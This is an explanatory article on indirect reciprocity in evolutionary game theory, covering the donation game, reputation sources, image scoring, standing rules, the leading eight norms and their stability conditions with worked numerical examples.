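# Indirect reciprocity and reputation in animals, people and artificial agents

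## What is indirect reciprocity?

Indirect reciprocity is a form of cooperation in which one individual helps another because the other has helped a third. Russell (2016), in *Reciprocity and Reputation*, summarises it as "A observes B help C, therefore A helps B." Evolutionary biologists study it as one way natural selection could favour helping non-relatives, even when the act itself leaves the helper worse off. Economists became interested in it because a growing share of trade takes place between strangers who deal with each other only once.

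B seems to lose by helping C, who may never be able to return the help. The proposed explanation is that others often see B help, which gives B a reputation as a helper, and A's later help makes up for B's loss. Sigmund (2013), in *The basis of morality*, describes this as a vicarious return, because A, rather than C, returns B's help. B may never help A in return either, but D may have seen what A did and can help A. As long as this continues, those who help tend to receive help, even if no two individuals ever meet twice.

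### The donation game

Most of the theory rests on the donation game. Two individuals are drawn at random from a population and randomly assigned the roles of donor and recipient. The donor can give the recipient a benefit b at a cost c to itself, where b is larger than c. If the donor refuses, neither gains or loses anything. Benefits and costs can be measured in offspring, money or points, depending on the model. Every worked example from here on uses b = 5 and c = 1.

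Played once, the game gives the donor no reason to help: helping leaves the donor at −1 and refusing leaves the donor at 0. Yet a population of helpers does far better than a population of refusers. Someone who acts once as donor and once as recipient nets 4 among helpers and nothing among refusers. If two players decide at the same moment whether to help each other, the result is the well-known Prisoner's Dilemma. A player's own payoffs are then:

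| | The other helps | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player helps** | 4 | −1 |
| **Player refuses** | 5 | 0 |

Refusing earns one point more in either column, although both players would rather have 4 each than 0 each.

Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, turn this into a model of indirect reciprocity by having each individual play many rounds, sometimes as donor and sometimes as recipient, but never with the same partner twice. The victim of a refusal can therefore never retaliate, and only third parties who know about the refusal can make the refuser suffer for it. Sigmund concedes that such models are artificial devices, useful for thought experiments. They isolate the effect of reputation from other things that might keep people cooperating.

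### Other reasons to help

Suppose A spends a day mending B's roof. If A does it because B once mended C's roof, this is indirect reciprocity. A's help could also have at least four other explanations.

If A helps B because B mended A's roof last spring, that is direct reciprocity. The textbook strategy is Tit for Tat, in which A helps B at their first meeting and then copies whatever B did last time. A needs only personal experience of B, but the two must be likely to meet again.

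Suppose a stranger once mended A's roof, and A passes the favour on to B without knowing anything about B's record. This is generalized reciprocity. Sigmund's example is a person who holds a door open because somebody has just held one open for them. Theorists also call it "upstream" reciprocity, to distinguish it from "downstream" reciprocity, which depends on the recipient's reputation. Nowak and Sigmund count both as indirect reciprocity, but here "indirect reciprocity" means only the downstream kind. Upstream help is easier to exploit because it isn't directed towards those who help. According to Nowak and Sigmund, it can persist in very short closed loops (A helps B, B helps C, C helps A), but defectors take over when players meet at random.

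A third possibility is that A wants a partner to share a fishing boat, has seen how hard B worked on C's roof, and mends B's roof to start a partnership. This is partner choice, in which A uses B's reputation to decide whom to deal with, whereas an indirect reciprocator uses it to decide whether to help a given person. In *The benefits of being seen to help others*, Roberts, Raihani and colleagues (2021) argue that the two should be kept distinct. In indirect reciprocity, rewarding a helper leaves A one point worse off. In partner choice, A expects to profit from the partnership, so there is no sacrifice to explain. B's original good deed need not have benefited C, since its function was to advertise B. Unlike indirect reciprocity, partner choice also predicts that people will try to outdo each other in generosity, because each has to be more helpful than the other candidates.

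Roberts and colleagues think that researchers have too often used "indirect reciprocity" for any benefit that reaches a helper through third parties. They also doubt how far true indirect reciprocity extends, because people in a large, fluid society who will never meet again are unlikely to know each other's records. Their challenge is fair, since an experiment in which generous people end up better off does not by itself show whether indirect reciprocity or some other benefit from third parties is the reason.

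Finally, A and B may live under adjoining roofs, so that a leak on B's side would rot A's beams. A then gains from repairing B's roof, regardless of what B has done or will do. Biologists call this a by-product benefit, or say that A has a stake in B's welfare, and this kind of help requires neither memory nor reputation.

Some strategies combine features of direct and indirect reciprocity. A player of "Observer Tit for Tat" checks how a partner has treated others before their first meeting, then relies on personal experience. Roberts and colleagues count this as direct reciprocity because the same two individuals exchange favours.

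### Reputation and its three channels

Russell defines reputation as knowledge of an individual's typical behaviour, based on knowledge of its past behaviour. In practice, a reputation is what an observer expects of an individual, given what the observer knows of its past. Observers can hold different expectations, so one individual can have several reputations at once. This definition is broader than the everyday one, in which a reputation is something people talk about, and it can include animals because it does not require language. An observer only has to remember what a particular individual did and treat that individual differently as a result.

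Roberts and colleagues prefer a narrower sense of the word, which covers what third parties learn by observation or gossip but not what a partner learns first-hand. The broader sense has the advantage of including all the sources of information. Russell, following earlier work on animal signals, distinguishes three such sources.

A can learn about B through direct encounters. This requires A to recognise B when they meet again and remember how the last encounter went. A must also have risked a first encounter with no information about B, when a helper is most exposed to exploitation.

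In *bystander observation*, A has watched B deal with C. This is harder for A, who must be within sight or earshot, keep track of who did what to whom, and treat B's conduct towards C as a guide to how B is likely to treat A. But A learns without risk, because if B turns out to be violent, C is the one who gets hurt. Russell likens the bystander to a scrounger who eats food that another animal found. A's inference can still be wrong, since B may be kind only to friends. A small sample can also mislead A. Someone who is friendly seven times out of ten will look like an enemy to an observer who saw just one of the other three occasions, and Russell suggests that it might take ten sightings to get the proportion right.

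In *gossip*, A hears about B from someone else. This requires language, or something that serves the same function, including a way to refer to absent individuals. Sigmund reports a colleague's remark: "For direct reciprocity, you need a face; for indirect reciprocity, you need a name." Strictly, the need for a name applies to gossip and not to indirect reciprocity in general, because a bystander who sees B act can recognize B later by face. A listener also has to decide whether to believe the speaker.

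Russell guesses that direct experience is the most reliable source of information about B, followed by observation and then gossip. A bystander misses some events and sees only how B treats other people. Gossip comes through at least one other person, and lying is easier than faking an act in plain view. Russell bases this ranking on plausibility rather than measurement. However, gossip can cover the most people, followed by observation and then direct experience. Gossip can include people A has never seen, which becomes valuable once a group is too large for anyone to know everyone first-hand.

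Russell names three conditions for indirect reciprocity: third parties can observe favours, they have some motivation to reward the helper, and what they observed influences what they do. The motivation can be almost anything. An observer may hope to profit from a cooperative neighbour, enjoy being generous, or understand how the whole group gains from such habits. Russell also allows for cases with no motive in the psychological sense, where having watched the helper simply makes the observer more likely to reward it. The term therefore describes a pattern of behaviour, which an animal can show without making what we would call a moral judgement.

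(One trap in the literature: Russell calls what a bystander learns "indirect reputation". That is a source of information, whereas indirect reciprocity is the system of helping that such information makes possible.)

### Assessment rules and action rules

Theorists model indirect reciprocity with two rules. An *assessment rule* determines how an observer labels a donor after seeing the donor help or refuse. An *action rule* determines whether a donor helps, given the recipient's label. Together, the two rules make up a *social norm*, a term with a much narrower meaning here than in everyday use. Most models use only two labels, good and bad.

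*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) writes the action rule as S(X), where X is the recipient's reputation. The usual discriminating donor has S(good) = help and S(bad) = refuse. The assessment rule is R(X, A), the probability that a donor is judged good after taking action A towards a recipient with reputation X. If R is always 0 or 1, the rule is deterministic. A value of 0.3 for some kind of refusal would mean that observers still judge the donor good three times in ten.

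Assessment rules differ in how much information they use. *First-order information* is whether the donor helped. *Image scoring* uses only this, so in the notation above, R is 1 after help and 0 after refusal, whatever the value of X. *Second-order information* adds the recipient's reputation, and so whether the recipient deserved help. If B refuses to help C, an image scorer lowers B's reputation regardless of who C is, but an observer with a second-order rule may consider the refusal justified if C is known for refusing to help. Third-order rules also use the donor's own previous reputation, so the same act can give one donor a good reputation and another a bad one.

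The number of possible rules grows quickly with their order. A first-order rule labels two cases (helped, refused), which gives 2² = 4 possible rules. Nowak and Sigmund observe that only one of these makes sense, since the others label everyone as good, label everyone as bad, or label only those who refuse as good. A second-order rule labels four cases and a third-order rule labels eight, which gives 16 and 256 possible rules. Action rules can also become more complex. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) covers norms in which the donor's decision depends on both parties' reputations. Under such a norm, a donor with a bad reputation might help recipients of any reputation in order to repair its own.

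Observers need more information to make more refined judgements. To decide whether B was justified in refusing to help C, an observer must know C's reputation, which depends on whom C helped or refused, what those people had done earlier, and so on.

Modelers must also choose whose opinion counts. Under *public assessment*, everyone holds the same opinion of each individual. Ratings on the auction site eBay come close, since every member can look up the same score. Both of the 2025 papers just mentioned assume public reputations, which keeps the mathematics manageable. Under *private assessment*, each observer keeps a separate list of opinions. In *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2022), for instance, all individuals watch the same act but update their opinions independently, and any of them may make a mistake. Modelers must then specify whose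 view matters at each step. In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023), the donor acts on its own opinion of the recipient, and each observer then judges the donor using the observer's own opinion of the recipient. Private assessment seems the more natural assumption when only a few people witness each event.

### Evolutionary stability

Once the rules are specified, a theorist can ask which of them would last. Evolutionary game theory assumes that strategies with higher payoffs spread, because offspring inherit them or others imitate them. It does not assume that players reason their way to the best strategy. A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, once it is common, a rare alternative cannot displace it.

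In the running example, everyone acts equally often as donor and as recipient, and we count the payoff from one turn in each role. If nobody ever helps, everyone earns 0, and a lone helper would earn −1. Universal refusal is therefore stable, which makes it hard to explain how cooperation begins. If everybody helps unconditionally, everyone earns 4, but a lone refuser would earn 5, so refusers multiply and unconditional helping fails the test.

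Now suppose everyone helps players with good reputations, refuses those with bad ones, and can see all records. A lone player who always refuses can earn 5 only until the first refusal becomes known. After that, the refuser earns 0 while the others still earn about 4. So discriminating helpers can keep refusers out, at least when information is perfect.

Discriminating helpers can beat every cheat they meet and still be displaced by unconditional helpers. When there is nobody to refuse, both kinds of helper get the same payoff of 4, so unconditional helpers can become more common by chance. Once there are enough of them, people who refuse to help can live at their expense.

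### Where the idea came from

Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* that the praise and blame of others strongly influence how willing people are to help. The modern theory starts with direct reciprocity. In *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), the biologist Robert Trivers showed how selection can act against individuals who take help but do not return it, and applied the model to cleaning symbioses, warning cries in birds and human altruism.

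Richard Alexander, also a biologist, extended this to rewards that come from someone other than the recipient. He drew the distinction in 1979 and made it central to *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), where he claimed that moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity. His concept was broader than the current one. In one of his examples, A helps B, C watches and later helps A, and then A helps C, so C watches mainly to find a good partner for direct reciprocity. He also counted the success of one's group as a kind of return. Sigmund recounts that later modellers dropped the final step, ruled out second meetings between the same two individuals, and found that cooperation could still survive. Alexander's broader concept is probably the source of some of the present confusion between indirect reciprocity and partner choice.

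Marietta Leina, in a doctoral thesis on helping games, traces another reputation rule, "good standing", to the economist Robert Sugden's work of 1986. In a standing model, a player can refuse to help someone who has lost good standing without losing their own, which makes it a second-order rule. Beraldo (2010), in *Good standing and cooperation*, describes standing and image scoring as the two main accounts of how indirect reciprocity might work. Nowak and Sigmund published image scoring later, in 1998, but their simpler model prompted most of the research since.

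## When does it pay to help those who have helped others?

Helping somebody with a good record takes as much from the helper as helping anybody else. The helper benefits only if their own record later attracts enough help from others. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) worked out when this happens by simulating a population whose members keep score of each other's behaviour, then solving a simpler version mathematically. Their best-known result is that, for helping to benefit the donor, the probability of knowing the recipient's record must be greater than c/b, where c is what the donor gives up and b is what the recipient gains. Later theorists objected to the scoring rule because it lowers the reputations of people who refuse to help cheats.

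### The image-scoring model

In the simulations, every player has a score that starts at 0. A donor and a recipient are repeatedly chosen at random. The donor gains one point for helping or loses one for refusing, and the recipient's score stays the same. Each player's strategy is a whole number k, and they help only recipients with a score of at least k. A player with k = 0 therefore helps newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused. Scores range from −5 to +5 and k from −5 to +6, so players with k = −5 help everybody and players with k = +6 help nobody.

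At the end of each generation, players leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs. Offspring inherit their parent's k but start with a score of 0. The first simulation had 100 players, a benefit of 1, a cost of 0.1 and 125 donor–recipient pairs per generation. Each player had 2.5 interactions on average, so the same two players almost never met twice. The population started with a random mix of strategies. After 150 generations it consisted almost entirely of k = 0 players, and by generation 166 every other strategy had died out.

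Nowak and Sigmund found that cooperation could prevail with about two interactions per lifetime, even though a defector then has only a one in four chance of being open to punishment, since it must first be a donor and then a recipient. But the benefit of help in their model was ten times the cost, twice the ratio in our running example.

When Nowak and Sigmund added mutation, giving one in every thousand offspring a random strategy, the population no longer settled into a stable state. Discriminating players (k = 0 or −1) dominated for a long time, until players who helped almost anyone became common by chance. Defectors then exploited these players and took over, and eventually discriminators displaced the defectors. Cooperation lasted much longer in simulations without unconditional helpers.

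Nowak and Sigmund also tried a version in which about ten randomly chosen players watched each interaction. Only these onlookers and the recipient updated their opinion of the donor, and a donor with no information about a recipient assumed a score of 0. Over ten million generations, cooperative strategies (k of 0 or less) made up an average of 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50, and 18% of a population of 100. Each population had the same number of interactions per player, but a smaller share of the larger groups saw each act.

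### How much do donors need to know?

To find out how much information is enough, Nowak and Sigmund reduced the scores to two labels, good and bad, based only on a player's most recent act as a donor. *Discriminators* help good recipients and refuse bad ones, while defectors refuse everyone. A discriminator knows the recipient's record with probability q and otherwise assumes the recipient is good. Nowak and Sigmund showed that once there are enough discriminators for cooperation to work, selection favours those who trust strangers more readily, because helping a stranger earns them a good label.

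The argument is easiest to follow in a table of payoffs. Each entry is what the player in that row earns from one turn as donor and one as recipient.

| | Partner is a discriminator | Partner is a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Discriminator** | b − c | −c(1 − q) |
| **Defector** | b(1 − q) | 0 |

Two discriminators help each other. A discriminator who meets a defector recognises it with probability q and refuses to help. With probability 1 − q, the discriminator helps by mistake, losing c and giving the defector b. The table assumes that defectors already have a bad label and that discriminators always see each other as good.

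Suppose almost everyone is a discriminator. They earn b − c each, and a lone defector earns b(1 − q). The defector does worse if

b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to **q > c/b**.

With b = 5 and c = 1, donors must know more than a fifth of all records to stop defection from spreading. If they know only a tenth, the defector earns 4.5 while everybody else earns 4. If they know half, the defector earns only 2.5. Refusing to help saves the defector c, but it loses b whenever the next donor knows its record, an average loss of qb.

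Nowak and Sigmund point out the resemblance to Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours helping relatives when the degree of relatedness exceeds c/b. In indirect reciprocity, the probability of knowing the recipient's record takes the place of relatedness.

It also takes time for defectors to acquire a bad label. Nowak and Sigmund calculate that the average number of rounds in a lifetime must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). In the running example, this is 1.5 rounds if everybody knows every record, but 9 rounds if q is 0.25. The required number grows without limit as q falls towards the threshold of 0.2.

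Even then, we only know that established discriminators can keep out a *rare* defector. In a population that is half discriminators and half defectors, each player meets both types equally often. Discriminators do better if

(b − c) − c(1 − q) > b(1 − q), which simplifies to **q > 2c/(b + c)**.

In the running example, this threshold is one third. Game theorists call a strategy *risk-dominant* if it does better than its rival in an even mix of the two. Suppose q is 0.25, between the two thresholds. When nearly everyone discriminates, a discriminator earns 4 and a defector earns 3.75, but in an even mix, the discriminator earns 1.625 and the defector earns 1.875.

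The thresholds differ because defectors refuse to help anyone, so a good reputation benefits a player only when that player meets a discriminator. When half the population defects, a discriminator's good label brings in help only half as often, and the discriminator also wastes help on defectors it fails to recognise. The table implies that discriminators must make up more than c(1 − q)/[q(b − c)] of the population to do better than defectors. In our example, that is 75% of the population when q is 0.25, 50% when q is one third, and 25% when q is one half. A group's members may therefore know enough about each other to sustain cooperation once discriminators are common, but not enough for it to spread while they are rare.

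### The cost of refusing

In the payoff table, discriminators always look good to one another, but under image scoring, a discriminator that refuses to help a defector gets the same bad label as the defector. *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity* (Sigmund, 2015) calls this the paradox of the discriminating strategy. A discriminator can recover its good label by helping the next good recipient, but may miss out on help in the meantime.

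Suppose everyone knows all records and acts once as donor and once as recipient in every round, and that another round follows with probability w. A player who refuses to help a defector saves c now but loses b in the next round if its donor is a discriminator. If a share x of the population discriminates, the expected loss is wbx. With w = 0.9 and nearly everyone discriminating, the player loses about 4.5 to save 1.

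The same calculation deters defectors. If a good reputation is valuable enough to make defection unprofitable, it's too valuable to give up by refusing anyone, even a defector. In Nowak and Sigmund's equations for this case, whenever unconditional helpers do better than defectors, they also do better than discriminators, as long as there are some defectors for discriminators to refuse.

Refusals also make good reputations scarcer. If 90 discriminators and 10 defectors all start with a good label, Nowak and Sigmund's formula gives about 90 players with a good label in the second round, 81 in the third and 39 in the tenth. If five of the ten defectors were unconditional helpers instead, the number would level off at about 50, because these five always keep their good label.

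A single mistake can set off a chain of refusals even when there are no defectors. Suppose everyone is a discriminator, and A intends to help B but fails to. Observers see a refusal and label A bad. In the next round C meets A and refuses to help, as the rule requires, so C becomes bad. D then refuses C, and E refuses D. A regains a good label by helping someone else, and C will do the same, but by then someone new has a bad label. Each refusal leaves the donor 1 better off and the recipient 5 worse off.

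Each further mistake starts another chain. If intended help fails one time in a hundred, the share of good players falls by 1% per round, so half the population is bad after about 69 rounds. In Sigmund's calculation, everyone in a population of only discriminators ends up with a bad image.

Someone who helps everybody would break the chain. If F helps E despite E's bad label, F stays good and nobody has a reason to refuse F. Unconditional helpers therefore keep better reputations than discriminators, earn more and spread. Once discriminators are scarce, defectors can spread too. Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues (2026) call this the scoring dilemma in *A model of local and global reciprocity*.

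Sigmund reports that discriminators and unconditional helpers can coexist when intended help sometimes fails. They balance where discriminators lose as much by refusing to help as they save. With w = 0.9 and one failure in a hundred, discriminators make up about 22% of the population at that point. But defectors earn as much as everyone else there, so selection doesn't drive them out, and chance fluctuations eventually lead the whole population to defect.

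Nowak and Sigmund show that frequent attacks by defectors can protect cooperation, using a model in which players make no mistakes and each generation lasts two rounds. With our numbers, in a population of discriminators and unconditional helpers, defectors fail immediately if discriminators make up more than 40% and take over if discriminators make up less than 25%. Between these values, defectors multiply for a while by exploiting the unconditional helpers, then die out and leave a population with more discriminators than before. Defectors win only if the gap between attacks is long enough for the share of discriminators to drift below 25%.

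### The case for standing

Two papers in the early 2000s used these problems to argue for Sugden's good-standing rule, under which refusing someone in bad standing does not harm the donor's own standing. Leimar and Hammerstein (2001) studied a population with a more complex structure than Nowak and Sigmund's. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) reports that they found standing better than image scoring at establishing cooperation. They objected to image scoring for the reason given above, that a player who correctly refuses a low scorer lowers its own score and may go without help afterwards.

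Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, showed that once errors are possible, indirect reciprocity cannot be based on image scoring, whereas a standing strategy is evolutionarily stable. In the example above, C would keep a good standing after refusing A, so D would help C and the chain would stop there. But D would have to know about A's standing as well as C's refusal.

Nowak and Sigmund already noted in 1998 that discriminators lose their good score by refusing to help bad recipients, and they thought Sugden's rule was probably closer to how people behave. They defended image scoring as less demanding for the players. An observer with incomplete information can mistake a justified refusal for an unjustified one, and under a standing rule such as Sugden's, that error can spread too.

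### Can image scoring be repaired?

Milinski develops this defence by arguing that, under a standing rule, not knowing about one earlier interaction can make it impossible to judge whether a refusal was justified. An image score is a running total, so someone with a score of +15 looks helpful even if an observer has missed a few acts. This is a good argument against relying on standing when information is patchy, but it doesn't explain why anyone should refuse to help a defector if refusing leaves them worse off.

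A player who has built up a score of +15 can turn away several defectors and still have a positive score, but can also do so after turning away people who deserve help. Nowak and Sigmund simulated players who stopped helping once their own score was high enough. The most common strategy was to help recipients with a score of at least 0, but only while the donor's own score was below 1, and donors helped in just 55% of interactions. When players considered only their own score, cooperation fell below 0.1%.

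A more promising repair is to forgive isolated refusals. Sigmund cites work by Ulrich Berger (2011) on "tolerant scoring", in which a donor samples two of the recipient's past actions and refuses to help only if both were refusals. This rule can sustain cooperation stably, and it still requires only first-order information. It stops the chains because two refusals rarely occur by accident, while a committed defector has always refused both times and so gets nothing. If everyone uses the rule, the two actions are independent, and intended help fails one time in a hundred, the overall rate of refusals settles at about 1 in 99, whereas under ordinary image scoring it climbs until nobody helps.

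Other models drop the assumption that q stays constant, since people usually get to know more members of their group as they get older. Sigmund reports that in several of these models, including one in *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard* (Brandt and Sigmund, 2005), the mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers can become stable enough to repel small groups of defectors, given suitable assumptions about how knowledge grows.

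Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, models donors who can choose to help anyone in their group or nobody. Random pairing produced the familiar cycles of cooperation and defection, but partner choice produced almost maximal cooperation. With choice, a donor can refuse a defector without lowering its own score, because it can help someone else instead. Image scoring still has this problem when donors have no such choice, as when a driver comes across a single stranded motorist.

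Kawakatsu and colleagues keep image scoring in its simplest form and add direct reciprocity. Their players belong to small neighbourhoods. They play Tit for Tat with neighbours, copying the neighbour's last action within the neighbourhood, and use public image scores to decide which strangers to help. An unconditional helper now does worse than its neighbours, because it helps them more often than they help it, and must make up the difference among strangers. A defector gains no advantage over its neighbours, who soon stop helping it, and strangers refuse to help it because of its bad reputation. With the right mix of interactions between neighbours and between strangers, neither type can invade.

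For neighbourhoods of two, such a mix exists if b/c > 1/[(1 − 2α)(1 − ε)], where α is the probability of misjudging an act and ε the probability that intended help fails. With both at 10%, the benefit need only exceed about 1.4 times the cost. But unconditional helpers can invade if too many dealings are with strangers, and defectors can invade if too many are with neighbours. The repair also becomes harder as neighbourhoods grow, and it can fail in large enough ones.

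## How should refusing to help a bad person be judged?

When a donor refuses to help someone with a bad reputation, an image scorer thinks less of the donor, while an observer who follows a standing rule does not. Theorists have compared these two judgments with many alternatives, mostly under public assessment, so this section assumes that everyone agrees about who is good and who is bad. Several of the rules below work much worse when people disagree.

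Under all the main rules, helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad. The rules differ over bad recipients. Observers can approve or condemn a donor who helps a bad recipient, and approve or condemn one who refuses, which gives four second-order rules. According to *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, these four appear most often in the literature.

| | Helps good | Refuses good | Helps bad | Refuses bad |
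|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | good | bad | good | bad |
| **Simple standing** | good | bad | good | good |
| **Stern judging** | good | bad | bad | good |
| **Shunning** | good | bad | bad | bad |

Suppose A, B, C, D and F all start with good reputations. F helps everybody, and the others help only recipients with good reputations. The table below shows the donor's new reputation under each rule after each of five acts, the first of which is a mistake.

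| | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. A tries to help B but fails** | A bad | A bad | A bad | A bad |
| **2. C refuses A** | C bad | C good | C good | C bad |
| **3. D meets C** | refuses; D bad | helps; D good | helps; D good | refuses; D bad |
| **4. F helps A** | F good | F good | F bad | F bad |
| **5. A helps B** | A good | A good | A good | A good |
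| **Still bad at the end** | C, D | nobody | F | C, D, F |

Image scoring and shunning both produce the familiar chain of refusals. Under simple standing and stern judging, the damage stops with A. But under stern judging, F loses a good reputation by helping someone who didn't deserve it.

These differences add up over time. Suppose everyone helps good recipients and refuses bad ones, and observers assign the wrong label one time in a hundred. A donor who meets a good recipient is then labelled good 99% of the time under all four rules. A donor who meets a bad recipient is labelled good 99% of the time under simple standing and stern judging, but only 1% of the time under image scoring and shunning. In the long run, 99% of the population is good under the first pair of rules and 50% under the second. Reducing the error rate doesn't raise the 50%, because mistaken good labels become rarer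 along with mistaken bad ones.

### The leading eight

In two papers published in 2004 and 2006, the theoretical biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa asked which norms can sustain cooperation. They took all 256 third-order assessment rules, which also consider the donor's previous reputation, and combined each with 16 action rules, for a total of 4,096 norms. There are 16 action rules because a donor can help or refuse in each of four situations (good or bad donor, good or bad recipient).

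Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, summarise the test as two requirements. First, when everyone follows the norm, cooperation must approach 100% as errors become rare. Second, when errors are rare but still happen, anyone who follows a different action rule must earn less than everyone else. The deviants in these calculations can change how they act but not how others judge them, because a few individuals can't change a community's standards.

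Eight norms passed, and theorists call them the "leading eight". Podder, Righi and Takács (2021) report in *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* that average payoffs under these norms come close to the maximum, b − c, even if the benefit of help (b) only slightly exceeds its cost (c). Simple standing and stern judging are the only second-order rules among them.

All eight norms agree on the following:

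- Helping a good recipient is good, even if the donor was bad before. A bad donor can therefore make amends.
- Refusing a good recipient is bad, whatever the donor's reputation.
- A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good.

Image scoring and shunning do not satisfy the third point. Together, the three points determine five of the eight possible judgments, because the first two apply to both good and bad donors. Each of the remaining three judgments can be either good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms.

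| | Good donor helps bad | Bad donor helps bad | Bad donor refuses bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L1, standing** | good | good | bad |
| **L2, consistent standing** | bad | good | bad |
| **L3, simple standing** | good | good | good |
| **L4** | good | bad | good |
| **L5** | bad | good | good |
| **L6, stern judging** | bad | bad | good |
| **L7, staying** | good | bad | bad |
| **L8, judging** | bad | bad | bad |

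The action rules follow from these judgments. Under all eight norms, donors help good recipients, and good donors refuse to help bad ones. A bad donor who meets a bad recipient helps only under L1 and L2, because those are the only norms under which helping restores the donor's reputation and refusing does not.

The three free judgments matter little when errors are rare, because bad people are then rare too. A good donor who meets a bad person already gives up less by refusing than by helping, so observers only need to let donors who refuse keep their good reputations, and don't have to condemn those who help.

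*The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) proposed L7 as a rule for withholding judgment. If the recipient is bad, the donor's reputation stays the same whatever the donor does.

### What a good reputation is worth

Ohtsuki and Iwasa found their norms by checking every candidate. Nikoleta Glynatsi, Christian Hilbe and Yohsuke Murase derived a general test in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, which also works when errors are common. It requires one new quantity, Δv, the long-term advantage of having a good reputation instead of a bad one. A norm is evolutionarily stable if and only if, in each of the four situations a donor can face,

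[R(help) − R(refuse)] × Δv > c where the norm says to help,

[R(help) − R(refuse)] × Δv < c where it says to refuse.

R is the probability that the donor ends up with a good reputation, allowing for errors. The left-hand side is therefore the donor's expected gain in reputation from helping, and c is the payoff the donor gives up to help.

For second-order rules with discriminating donors, Δv equals b. On average, a player is a recipient once before acting as donor again, and a good reputation earns b on that turn. The player then gets a new reputation that doesn't depend on the old one.

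In our running example (b = 5, c = 1), and ignoring errors, helping a good recipient gains the donor 5 in reputation at a cost of 1, so donors help. With a bad recipient, the gain is 0 under simple standing and −5 under stern judging, so donors refuse, as they should. Under image scoring, the gain is 5, so donors would do better to help bad recipients, which makes the norm unstable. Shunning passes this test, since the donor ends up bad either way and saves the cost by refusing, but it leaves a great many people with bad reputations.

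Once errors are included, simple standing and stern judging have the same condition for stability:

b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)],

where μ is the probability that observers assign the wrong label, μₑ the probability that intended help fails, and ε the probability that observers mistake a refusal for help. If all three are 10%, the benefit must be at least about 1.5 times the cost. If wrong labels are the only errors, both norms remain stable in our example until observers are wrong 40% of the time, when tossing a coin would make them wrong 50% of the time.

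L7 is stable under the widest range of errors because a bad reputation is harder to lose. A bad donor can regain a good reputation in any encounter under stern judging, but only by meeting a good recipient under L7. If observers assign the wrong label one time in ten and make no other errors, the formula for L7 gives a good reputation a value of about 5.5, compared with 5 under stern judging.

Glynatsi and colleagues also describe sixteen more forgiving norms, the "secondary sixteen". Under these norms, a bad donor refuses to help a good recipient and regains a good reputation by doing so. A player with a bad reputation loses b but saves c on the next turn as donor, so a good reputation is worth only b − c. This must exceed c, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Among norms under which the same facts always lead to the same judgement, only the secondary sixteen and the leading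 eight are both stable and fully cooperative as the error rate approaches zero.

Observers can also forgive at random. In our example, suppose they always approve of help and overlook four out of five refusals, whoever the recipient is. Helping then raises the donor's chance of a good reputation by one fifth, which is worth 1, the same amount the donor gives up by helping. Everyone earns the same whatever they do, so defectors gain no advantage, but selection doesn't remove them either.

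### Should helping a bad person count against the donor?

Simple standing and stern judging are equally easy to stabilise, but many simulations have favoured stern judging. The best-known study, *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006), simulated 64 tribes of 64 people. Each tribe started with an assessment rule chosen at random from the 256 third-order rules. Within tribes, people copied the action rules of those with higher payoffs. Sometimes two tribes came into conflict, and the loser's assessment rule shifted towards the winner's. Pacheco and colleagues ran the simulation 500 times for each value of b, and stern judging emerged as the dominant rule whichever type of conflict they used, even though more complex rules were available.

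One explanation for stern judging's success is that it is unambiguous. In every encounter, one of the donor's choices earns a good reputation and the other a bad one, and anyone with a bad reputation can repair it in a single move. Another reason may be that it penalizes helping a bad recipient more heavily. Under simple standing, the helper loses only the 1 point given up by helping. Under stern judging, the helper also loses a good reputation worth 5, for a total of 6. The larger loss makes unconditional helpers much less likely to multiply by chance and leave the population open to defectors. Glynatsi and colleagues compared both norms with all 15 alternative action rules and found that, on average, deviating from stern judging lowered payoffs more.

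*Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) describes a broad consensus that stern judging produces the most cooperation of the four second-order rules. Simple standing comes close behind, while image scoring and shunning generally fail to raise cooperation above 50%. But the paper also finds that, under any of the four rules, a public institution for judging reputations could produce at least as much cooperation as stern judging usually does, given the right number of members and degree of strictness.

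The tribal simulation has limits. When one tribe defeated another, each of the eight judgments in the loser's rule could change separately, which Pacheco and colleagues concede is artificial. Errors were also rare, at one in a thousand.

Podder and colleagues tested the leading eight more severely by placing players on random networks and introducing a new defector about once every ten time steps. All eight norms kept cooperation high when information was complete and players changed strategy slowly. When players copied successful strategies more quickly, L3 to L6, which include simple standing and stern judging, were the first to fail. This is probably because these four norms approve of a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient, so a defector can gain a good reputation by refusing another defector. If half the population is bad, this will happen half the time.

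The strongest case for condemning help to bad people comes from games other than the donation game. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) examines games in which two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate. Observers judging one player can also consider what the other did, which raises the number of assessment rules to 65,536. Combining these with 16 action rules gives 1,048,576 norms.

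A group of 1,024 norms stood out as both highly stable and highly cooperative. They shared a property called "consistency", which means that when the other player follows the norm, observers approve of a player who does what the norm prescribes and disapprove of anyone who doesn't. Of the leading eight, only stern judging and L2 are consistent.

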